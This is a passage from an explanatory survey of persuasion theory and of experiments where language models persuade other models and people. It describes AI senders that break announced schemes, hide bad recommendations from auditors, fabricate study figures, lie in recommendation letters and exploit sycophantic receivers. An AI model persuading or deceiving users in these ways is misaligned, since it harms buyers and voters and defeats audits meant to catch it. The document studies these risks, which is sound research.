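In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a sender that announces a scheme for choosing messages but is only sometimes bound by it. The message comes from that scheme with a known probability, called the sender's credibility. Otherwise the sender looks at the truth and sends whatever it likes. The receiver can't tell which has happened. The model reduces to Bayesian persuasion when credibility is 1 and to cheap talk when it is 0.

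In the shop, an assistant that isn't bound by its announced scheme recommends everything. If credibility is *x* and the announced scheme recommends a share *q* of unsuitable products, the assistant recommends a share *xq* + (1 − *x*) of them overall. Buyers keep following its recommendations as long as this share is at most 3/7. At a credibility of 0.8, the assistant can still sell to 60% of buyers by announcing a *q* of 0.29 instead of 0.43. At 4/7, or about 57%, it has to announce a perfectly honest scheme, and sales are still 60%. Below 4/7, no announcement can keep the share low enough, and sales drop to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such collapses are possible, for some prior and some level of credibility, whenever a conflict of interest makes commitment valuable.

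An audit of the announced scheme can miss bad recommendations. At a credibility of 4/7, an auditor who sees the assistant only when it follows that scheme will never see it recommend an unsuitable product. Yet buyers get bad recommendations as often as they would under the best scheme with full commitment.

A receiver with more than two options can even gain from a less credible sender. In the main example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. It will make a large investment, counted as 2, if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, and a small one, counted as 1, if it is at least 25% but less than 75% sure. If the central bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a report from it that leaves the firm either 75% or 25% sure that the economy is good. The firm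 then invests 1.5 on average and profits no more than it would without the report.

If the bank resists political pressure only two times out of three, that report no longer convinces the firm, and the leader has to commission one that reveals everything. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If the bank is any less independent, no report can bring about a large investment. The buyer in the shop can't gain in this way, because when the assistant warns her, she already knows for certain that the product doesn't suit her, whereas the leader's original report hid some of the bad news.

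In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) weaken commitment differently. The receiver can't see the sender's rule but can see how often the sender sends each message, as employers might see a university's grade distribution. The sender can cheat only in ways that keep those frequencies the same. Their main example is a used-car dealer. With the same numbers as the shop, 30 of every 100 cars are good and the best scheme passes 60. If the dealer would rather keep good cars than bad ones, it could fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 of the 70 bad ones without changing the published pass rate. Buyers foresee this, so they buy nothing.

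A dealer that cares only about the number of sales gains nothing by swapping good cars for bad ones, so buyers can believe its original scheme. A school that earns more from placing strong students than weak ones has a reason to keep to its grading scheme. Whether publishing a shopping assistant's recommendation rate protects buyers likewise depends on how the operator makes money. With a flat commission, the 60% scheme is credible. If returns cost the operator money, it has a reason to favour buyers whom the product suits. But if those buyers would have come back later and bought the product anyway, the operator gains most by recommending it to everyone else, and publishing the rate does not protect buyers.

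The partial credibility model seems to fit most deployed assistants best, because their policies are fairly stable but hidden from users and open to change. How credible the buyer thinks the assistant is then matters as much as its actual credibility, and she has little evidence to judge by. Different parts of one answer can also fit different models. For example, a price with a working link to the shop is verifiable, while a claim that the headphones feel wonderful after three hours is cheap talk.

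### What people do in experiments

All these results assume that people reason correctly about the other side. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested this assumption in an experiment based on a single model that includes cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion as special cases. In the 2019 working-paper version, 384 New York University students played fixed roles and had a new partner each round. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red.

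The sender first chose a public signalling scheme, then learned the ball's colour and could secretly revise the scheme. The message came from the original scheme with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. Senders could lie about the colour in half the groups and could only conceal it in the others. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative each sender was by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a rational receiver would make.

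| Information | Source of figures | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | Theory | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable | Experiment | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable | Theory | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable | Experiment | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment raised informativeness when senders could lie and lowered it when they could only conceal. Senders also broke their promises, as expected. In the group with unverifiable information and 80% commitment, the informativeness of their original schemes was 0.43, compared with 0.02 for their secret revisions. Receivers gave much less weight to the announced scheme when it was unlikely to be the one in use.

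The largest departure from the theory came with full commitment, where banning lies more than doubled informativeness, from 0.34 to 0.77. The theory predicted no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who behaved as if they had no commitment. These senders disclosed too much when they could withhold information but not lie, and lied too much when lying was allowed. So a ban on false statements may protect people better than the theory predicts, at least against senders who are bad at strategy. A company that can test thousands of versions of its assistant's wording is less likely to make these mistakes.

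Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a disclosure experiment in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. If unravelling were complete, receivers would assume the worst of a silent sender, but many weren't sceptical enough. Senders' expectations of receivers were accurate on average and strongly affected how much they withheld. In the five-grade example, if buyers assume that silent sellers' grades average 2.5, sellers of 1s and 2s both do better by staying silent, so unravelling stops there.

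Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers got no repeated feedback. Someone who buys headphones every few years is in a similar position because she rarely finds out what the assistant left out. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies in which disclosure of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades also failed to unravel. They also cite cheap-talk experiments in which senders told the truth more often than predicted and receivers trusted them too much.

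### Language models as senders and receivers

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play both sender and receiver in a game that mixed checkable and uncheckable claims. The sender might be a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. The sender privately knew 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4, and the receiver could check half of them. For a used car, the receiver could check the service records but not how comfortable the car was to drive.

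One model, the sender, chose which facts to state, truthfully or not, and added a short persuasive note. It paid a cost for each fact it stated. Another model, the receiver, could pay for a few checks, between two and eight depending on the game, and then estimated all the facts, including those the sender left out. The sender scored points when the receiver's estimates were accurate for some facts and high for others. If a fully reliable check exposed a false claim, the sender lost all its points for persuasion in that round. Both models were told these rules and each other's incentives. Five models played in 30 versions of the game, with 90 rounds for each pairing at each size.

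Mahmud and colleagues reran the game with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver to isolate the effect of checking. Under cheap talk, where claims carried no penalty and could not be checked, Grok invented and exaggerated far more. Under disclosure, where the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact Grok stated, Grok mostly stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk. The theory predicts this order, but the test covered only one pair of models.

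The models were less consistent about treating silence as bad news. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far receivers' estimates of unstated facts fell below the average they should have expected before hearing anything. With 12 facts, all five models marked unstated facts down slightly. With 24, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini hardly marked them down, even though senders left out half or more of what mattered to their scores. This may have been reasonable, because senders were penalized for stating facts and so could have a reason to leave out good news too.

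| Model | Average score as sender | Average score as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers and vice versa. Kimi and Gemini fit that description, but GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a pattern. Sender scores ranged only from 0.45 to 0.52, while receiver scores ranged from −0.09 to 0.56, so the choice of model mattered much more for the receiver.

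Lying also brought little advantage. GPT-4.1-mini made essentially no false claims as a sender and still scored within 0.06 of the best. Kimi freely invented checkable facts, which worked well with 12 facts but less well with 24, when receivers could run more checks and caught it more often. The instructions told every sender to be persuasive, so the game tests how well models can persuade, not whether they would choose to. The receivers were all models too, so we can't infer from the scores how a human buyer would have responded to the same messages.

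Mahmud and colleagues also tried to make Grok a better receiver by telling it how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim. In the games with 24 facts, this closed about 24% of the gap between Grok and the best receiver in the tournament. Most of the improvement came from Grok spending less on checks without losing accuracy.

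## Do language models reveal information strategically?

In Mahmud and colleagues' game, every fact had a score, so researchers could easily work out what a sender had hidden. But most persuasion happens in ordinary prose, about questions with no reference answers to check against. To test whether models choose what to reveal as Bayesian persuasion describes, researchers first have to decide what counts as the state, the signalling scheme and the action when the messages are free text.

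### Scoring a debate

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, took several hundred claims from four collections of human arguments: a set that the AI company Anthropic used to measure persuasiveness, Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, the website debate.org, and Perspectrum, which gathers claims and evidence from debating sites. One model, the sender, argued for each claim to another, the receiver, which was instructed to be rational and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

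The claim defines the state, and the receiver's action is a stance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The sender's payoff is simply that number. The theory defines the gain from persuasion as the sender's payoff at the posterior minus its payoff at the prior, so here

persuasion gain = stance after the conversation − stance before it

A receiver who moves from 4 to 6 gives the sender a gain of 2.

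The signalling scheme is the hardest part of the theory to translate into an experiment, because it must specify what the sender says even when an honest message would hurt the sender. In Cheng and You's experiment, the sender argues for the claim whether or not it is right, so the experiment does not record what the same sender would have said if the truth had been different. The gain measures how far one model shifts another's beliefs, but not how close its messages come to an optimal scheme.

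Here are the average gains with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, as the receiver. All the senders date from early 2025 or before.

| Sender | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

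A single message had very little effect. Over three rounds in which the receiver asked questions and the sender answered them, the strongest models did much better than the others.

The three-round gains are too large for the theory. Suppose a rational receiver's stance is her expected position on the scale, rounded to the nearest whole number. Her expected position must, on average, stay where it began, so only rounding can raise her average stance. Rounding down at the start can add at most half a point, and rounding up at the end another half, for a total of 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude both exceeded that limit. Either Llama didn't update as a Bayesian would, or it initially gave too little credence to claims that were mostly sound. It certainly did so for the claim that ice melts into water when sufficiently heated, on which its initial stance was "somewhat neutral".

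Cheng and You find two patterns that they think fit the theory. Gains were generally larger when the receiver began with medium or high confidence in the claim, which only partly matches the theory's prediction that gains are largest at medium confidence. Larger models' messages also became less alike as the conversation went on. Cheng and You treat this as a sign of adaptive disclosure, in the spirit of Ely's work on timing, but a sender that answers a new question each round will also vary its messages, even if it withholds nothing.

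The senders could also make things up. In one conversation, DeepSeek-R1 backed its case with precise figures from sentencing data, a university study and a German school curriculum, and Llama, which couldn't check them, found them convincing. Because a model can cite any study it likes, its messages are closer to cheap talk than to the reports of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who can't misreport his results.

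To check that Llama was a reasonable receiver, Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts of its conversations with DeepSeek-R1. The reviewers thought Llama's stance had moved in a reasonable direction 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third, and they rated how reasonable the size of the change was at about 5 out of 7. Cheng and You did not test persuasion on the reviewers themselves.

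### Training a model to persuade

Cheng and You then trained a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward, in this case the persuasion gain. Training on about 2,700 claims, with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, raised the model's average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38. The trained model's gain was nearly as high as that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's.

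Some of the small model's improvement carried over to receivers not used in its training. With one of the two training methods, its three-round gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 against Qwen2.5-7B. The model had therefore learned something that was not specific to Llama, although the choice of receiver still affected the gain far more than training did. Even before training, the small model gained 1.21 from Mistral in a single round, five times what DeepSeek-R1 gained from Llama.

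Cheng and You say training taught the model to include more information. Their example is the claim about ice. The untrained model offered generalities about thermodynamics, while the trained one described how molecules break free of the crystal and gave the melting point. The trained model also falsely stated that the melting point rises as the ice gets warmer. Since the reward depended only on the receiver's stance, a mistake could lower it only if the receiver noticed.

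### Searching for the best scheme

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) kept more of the theory's structure. In one of its three games, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong, and wants all of them hired. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. The professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones, which gets two thirds of all the students hired. The other games involve a prosecutor and a judge, and police who decide how predictable to make their patrols.

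Each state is a written description, such as a student's background, and each message is a full letter. The scheme consists of the parts of the sender's prompt that shape the letter, such as its tone and level of detail. To represent commitment, Li and colleagues copy those parts into the receiver's prompt. A program then looks for an equilibrium:

1. Each side starts with a single prompt.
2. A language model writes a new prompt for each side that does better against the other side's current mix of prompts.
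3. The program adds the new prompts to a pool, plays more games, and recalculates how often each side should use each prompt.
4. It stops when neither side can find a better prompt.

When Li and colleagues reduced each letter to a yes or no, the search came close to the theoretical solution. After ten iterations, the players could gain only about 0.1 by switching strategy. The results were slightly worse with free prose. The senders learned to describe strong students honestly and misrepresent some weak ones. When the same receiver played several rounds and remembered them, the sender began honestly, then found that lying helped it. After the receiver retaliated, the sender settled on a fairly low rate of lying.

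But the models didn't produce these schemes unaided; a search over prompts found them. Li and colleagues note that models with safety training struggled to write letters that hid or blurred the truth. They therefore had another model grade how well each letter obscured the facts, and the sender used the grade to revise it. Removing this step hardly changed the final results, so searching over prompts was enough. A company that keeps whichever prompt sells best could therefore end up with a selective scheme that nobody asked for.

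Taking the scheme out of the receiver's prompt had little effect on how often the sender lied. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that without commitment the letters are cheap talk and employers ignore them. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated play lets reputation substitute for commitment. That may be right, but then the experiment provides little evidence that telling the receiver the scheme makes a difference.

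### Announcing the scheme in conversation

Users don't normally get a copy of an assistant's scheme. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, had the persuader describe its own. Someone selling a car might say that if the car were bad, there would be an 80% chance of the seller lying about it and a 20% chance of the seller admitting it. The listener can use these odds to decide how much a recommendation is worth. The highest probability of lying that still leaves her willing to accept is

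λ = *p*₀*u*₊ / ((1 − *p*₀)|*u*₋|)

where *p*₀ is her prior that the offer is good, *u*₊ is what she gains if she accepts a good offer, and *u*₋ is what she loses if she accepts a bad one. With a prior of 0.3 and equal stakes, this gives 3/7, the same as in the shop.

In one of the scenarios, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming, which has an 80% chance of working. He gains 1 if it works and loses 5 if it doesn't, so without more information he expects to lose 0.2 and refuses. Under the formula, Alice could recommend it in up to 80% of the cases where it would fail without making Bob expect a loss from following her advice. The scenario sets the figure at 30%, so a recommendation raises Bob's belief that it will work to 93% and his expected return to 0.58.

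He and colleagues compared four kinds of message in 100 scenarios. One announced the scheme and showed the calculation, and another put the same reasoning in everyday language. The other two were a simple pitch and one that used classic rhetorical techniques. These are the acceptance rates for DeepSeek-V3.1 as the persuader, averaged over five receiving models:

| Message | Probabilities and payoffs supplied | Models must infer them |
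|---|---|---|
| Scheme with calculation | 98% | 87% |
| Scheme in everyday language | 83% | 96% |
| Simple pitch | 58% | 84% |
| Rhetorical pitch | 56% | 86% |

Announcing a scheme helped a great deal when the models were given the numbers. When they had to infer the numbers, which is more like ordinary conversation, the calculation worked hardly better than a simple pitch.

It is odd that the announcement worked, because nothing holds the persuader to it. He and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptical listener could doubt the announced rule as easily as the recommendation. They answer that admitting to some dishonesty is more believable than claiming none. However, the prompt they print for the calculation version tells the persuader to aim for acceptance and keep the state secret. Under the rule it announces, the persuader would sometimes advise against the offer, but the prompt never has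 it do so, and a rational listener who knew this would ignore the whole message.

Further tests suggest that the receivers were responding partly to the message's format. In a run with a newer DeepSeek model on both sides, receivers that knew the theory accepted 80% of the time when the calculations were correct and 56% when they were wrong, so they did check the arithmetic to some extent. But they still accepted 75% of the time when calculations in the same format were irrelevant to the decision. In the everyday-language version, receivers underestimated how dishonest the announced rule was. In a small trial with 30 scenarios, acceptance fell from 97% to 33% when the receiver reasoned one step further about what the persuader was trying to do, then rose to 57% when the persuader addressed those doubts.

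### Adding framing

All of these senders also chose their words, which the standard theory leaves out. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the model. A frame is a message that the sender picks before learning the state, such as a clothing brand's slogan. It changes the receiver's prior in a way that need not follow Bayes' rule. The receiver then sees a signal that depends on the state, such as the size of a discount on a particular jacket, and updates her new prior by Bayes' rule.

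In the running example, suppose a cheerful slogan makes buyers think that 40% of products suit them, when the true figure is still 30%. The assistant can now recommend two thirds of the unsuitable products before buyers stop listening. It sells products to 77 buyers out of 100 instead of 60, but only 30 of them get a suitable one. Buyers believe a recommended product has a 50% chance of suiting them, but the real chance is 39%.

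Changing only the frame is much less reliable. If the assistant keeps its scheme fixed, the cheerful slogan doesn't increase sales, because everyone who gets a recommendation already buys. A slogan that lowered the prior to 0.29 would stop all sales, because a recommendation would no longer quite convince anyone. If the assistant could also adjust its scheme, it would still sell to about 59. Dütting and colleagues prove both results in general. With a fixed scheme, the sender's payoff can jump after a tiny change in the receiver's prior, and finding even a nearly optimal frame is computationally hard. When the sender chooses the frame and the scheme together, its payoff changes smoothly and the problem becomes easier.

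To apply this to real slogans, Dütting and colleagues use a language model to search for better wording and to predict what customers would believe after reading each slogan. A standard solver, rather than the language model, works out the signalling scheme, which determines what to reveal.

### Persuading without finding out what the other side wants

To plan what to disclose, a sender must know or find out what the receiver already believes and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents a game built around this requirement. Theory of mind is the ability to understand others through their beliefs and desires, and *planning* theory of mind is the use of that understanding to change what they do.

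In each game, the persuader wants the target to choose one of three policy proposals, say A. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. At first the target prefers C, and if she knew all nine she would prefer B. She chooses A only if she learns two particular effects and not the other two, so the persuader fails if it reveals nothing or everything. In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the *hidden* condition, it has to ask or guess.

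Moore and colleagues compared o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, with human persuaders. The targets were first a rational program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered no information, then people playing a role with assigned values, and finally people acting on their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Human, hidden | Human, revealed |
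|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the target was a program, o3 did well if it was shown the target's mental state and no better than chance if it wasn't. In the hidden condition, o3 disclosed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while human persuaders disclosed 2.5 and asked 6.1. With human targets, o3's disadvantage largely disappeared. In the role-playing experiment, it asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still succeeded about half the time.

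Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after each role-playing conversation. In the hidden condition, o3's messages persuaded people 51% of the time but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People weren't simply easier to fool, because across all the role-playing games their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games they were better. Part of the difference arose because the program kept its first choice whenever two options looked equally good. People may also have told o3 what they cared about without being asked.

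These results need some caution. Moore and colleagues discarded more than half of the games that used people's own values, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the values in her survey answers. The 94% therefore comes from only 18 games. With human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically clear only in the revealed condition. Even the rational program was an easier target than the receiver in the theory, because it took every fact at face value and didn't account for what the persuader left out.

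### Models standing in for people

Of the researchers discussed here, only Moore and colleagues tried to persuade people. In the other experiments, the receiver was a model, and the results depended heavily on which one. In Cheng and You's experiments, DeepSeek-R1's gain from a single message was 0.23 with Llama, 0.71 with Qwen and 1.48 with Mistral, and the data don't show which of these is most like a person. In He and colleagues' scenarios with the numbers supplied, a simple pitch from DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded a one-billion-parameter Gemma model 98% of the time and another copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 only 15% of the time. He and colleagues attribute the small models' compliance to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking.

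Models may also rank messages incorrectly. He and colleagues report that 25 AI researchers, comparing pairs of messages, preferred the ones based on Bayesian persuasion 63% of the time. That figure includes comparisons between two Bayesian messages, which a Bayesian message was bound to win. Without those, the figure is 273 out of 500, or about 55%. On persuasiveness alone, the researchers chose the Bayesian message over the ordinary one in 61 of 100 comparisons. The published totals for four model judges imply about 42 out of 100, so the models favored the ordinary message.

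Model receivers are a cheap way to find out whether a method works or to test one change at a time. But a gain of 1.27 points with Llama can't be used to estimate the effect on a person. This problem especially affects Dütting and colleagues' method, which depends on a model's guess about how customers will read a slogan. If the scheme is tuned exactly to that guess, slightly overestimating customers' optimism could end all sales.

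### Acting as predicted and reasoning as described

A model can act as the theory predicts without reasoning as the theory describes. In Mahmud and colleagues' game, Grok acted as predicted when it largely switched from inventing facts to omitting them under verifiable disclosure. Li and colleagues' senders also acted as predicted, after a search had selected their prompts. The models in both studies could have done this without working out what the receiver would believe after each possible message.

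A direct test of whether an assistant reasons as the theory describes would change one number and check whether its messages change as predicted. If buyers' prior rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the assistant should recommend 67% of unsuitable products instead of 43%. If their threshold for buying rises, it should recommend fewer. Moore and colleagues' hidden condition comes closest to such a test, and o3 failed it. They think o3 relies on learned associations between what people say and what they do, rather than on a causal model of people's minds, but they accept that weak multi-step planning or poor memory could produce the same scores. Newer models may well do better.

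The distinction matters most to a customer when the assistant knows little about her. An assistant that can't plan its questions will waste disclosures if she is guarded, much as o3 did with the program. But a shopping assistant with access to her past purchases and earlier chats is close to the revealed condition, where o3 beat human persuaders with every kind of target. The information a company gives its model about a customer may therefore matter more than the model's ability to infer it.

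## Do conversations with AI change what people believe?

In most of the experiments on strategic disclosure, the listener was another model. Researchers have also run many persuasion experiments with human listeners, usually about politics, and AI has done better in the newer ones. According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), a 2025 meta-analysis pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI about as persuasive as people on average. Results varied widely, depending mostly on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

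In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that backed one of the leading candidates in a real election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and Simon reports that relevant facts and evidence persuaded them.

A much larger study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere appeared in *Science* the same year. It covered almost 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. According to Simon's summary, a conversation moved opinions by about 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale and was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model.

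The *Science* researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Extra training raised the effect by as much as 51%, and changing the instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The most effective instruction was for the model to pack its answers with information. Tailoring arguments to each person's attitudes and demographics added little. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy.

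In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 did much better once it could see what its target knew and valued. Two of the facts helped the persuader and two hurt, so o3 had to know which to reveal. By contrast, tailoring has a weak effect in political arguments, where a model can easily find dozens of facts that all favour its side and risks little by using them all.

### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

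Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

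A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic instead. Researchers call this an *active control* because the comparison group also has a conversation. People's answers can drift when they rate the same thing twice, and a pleasant chat might make them more agreeable, but comparing against this group removes both influences. An effect of 5 points means that average agreement was 5 points higher than after a neutral chat, not that 5% of people changed sides.

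The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was a representative sample of online workers, and the second was the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers. The third was debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The fourth was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group except the first won £1,000.

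| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved people's views by about 13 points. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, and the AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten proposals. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

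In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters. For eight hours, 43 of them used a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, see which of their own past conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and was still 4.1 points below that of the AI in the same experiment.

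Elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed in some conversations, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

These experiments are strong evidence for the first premise of the argument for concern, that conversation with an AI system can change what people believe. They are weaker evidence that AI is more persuasive than humans in every setting, because the participants had volunteered for paid surveys and the people persuading them were strangers. A friend or a family doctor might do better than a champion debater. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited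 for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs, which would reduce the AI's speed advantage.

### How quantity persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage in persuasion to its supplying more information in the same conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Slowing the AI down also hurt its ratings for information more than its ratings for warmth, as expected if information was what mattered. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by six or seven.

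They also compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups in how much people's views changed. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

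But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The percentages for coaching imply that it raised the debaters from about 3 claims per conversation to fewer than 5. The slowed AI made 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12, about a third as many, reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If the same proportional change mattered as much at lower numbers of claims, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by something like 3.5 points. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive individually, or the total amount of text matters in its own right. The slowed AI and the debaters wrote fairly similar amounts, very roughly 350 and 280 words per conversation, compared with 1,900 for the AI at full speed.

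Even if the number of claims drives persuasion, it could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations.

It is sensible to treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong position when a person had to work to find each one, because good arguments for a bad position are hard to find. A language model can produce 37 claims for either side of most political questions, so the length of its list is weak evidence of which side is right. A listener who is still persuaded by the length makes the same mistake as the shopper who thinks her one favourable review was drawn at random.

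Quantity can also persuade when the claims are wrong. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in the effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as closely associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. This bears on the third premise, that people often cannot detect the influence or discount it. Participants could presumably tell that someone was arguing with them, but they couldn't tell which arguments to discount.

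Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, proposes a different mechanism, that AI is more persuasive because people argue with it less. Participants in the experiments discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial opinion. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought that an AI has no real opinion or a fixed one, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

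This could also partly explain Hackenburg and colleagues' result. They didn't tell participants who was human, but a 300-word reply that arrives within a second is a strong hint, and participants rated the AI as more human-like when it was slowed down. Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to think of objections. So slowing the AI might have made it less persuasive partly by making people more willing to argue.

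### Donations, and opinions months later

Changing a survey answer costs people no money, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to donate some. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments and was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

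Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, but most of its lead came from donors giving more. This shows that conversations with AI can change choices as well as beliefs, though only small choices were tested. People have little reason to resist giving away part of a £1 survey bonus, so the result may not apply to a monthly direct debit or a vote.

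Getting people to act took different instructions from changing their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations packed with information, the best kind for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action. A change in opinion therefore doesn't reliably predict what people will do.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants from the first three experiments, and 2,782 of them answered the same questions again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

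Surprisingly, a 14-minute chat still had a measurable effect after most of a year. If participants had merely been trying to please the researchers, the effect would probably have vanished. But an election campaign using this effect would have to talk to people shortly before they voted, or repeatedly, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Eight weeks with no set topic

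All these experiments paid people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it argues only when the conversation provides an opportunity.

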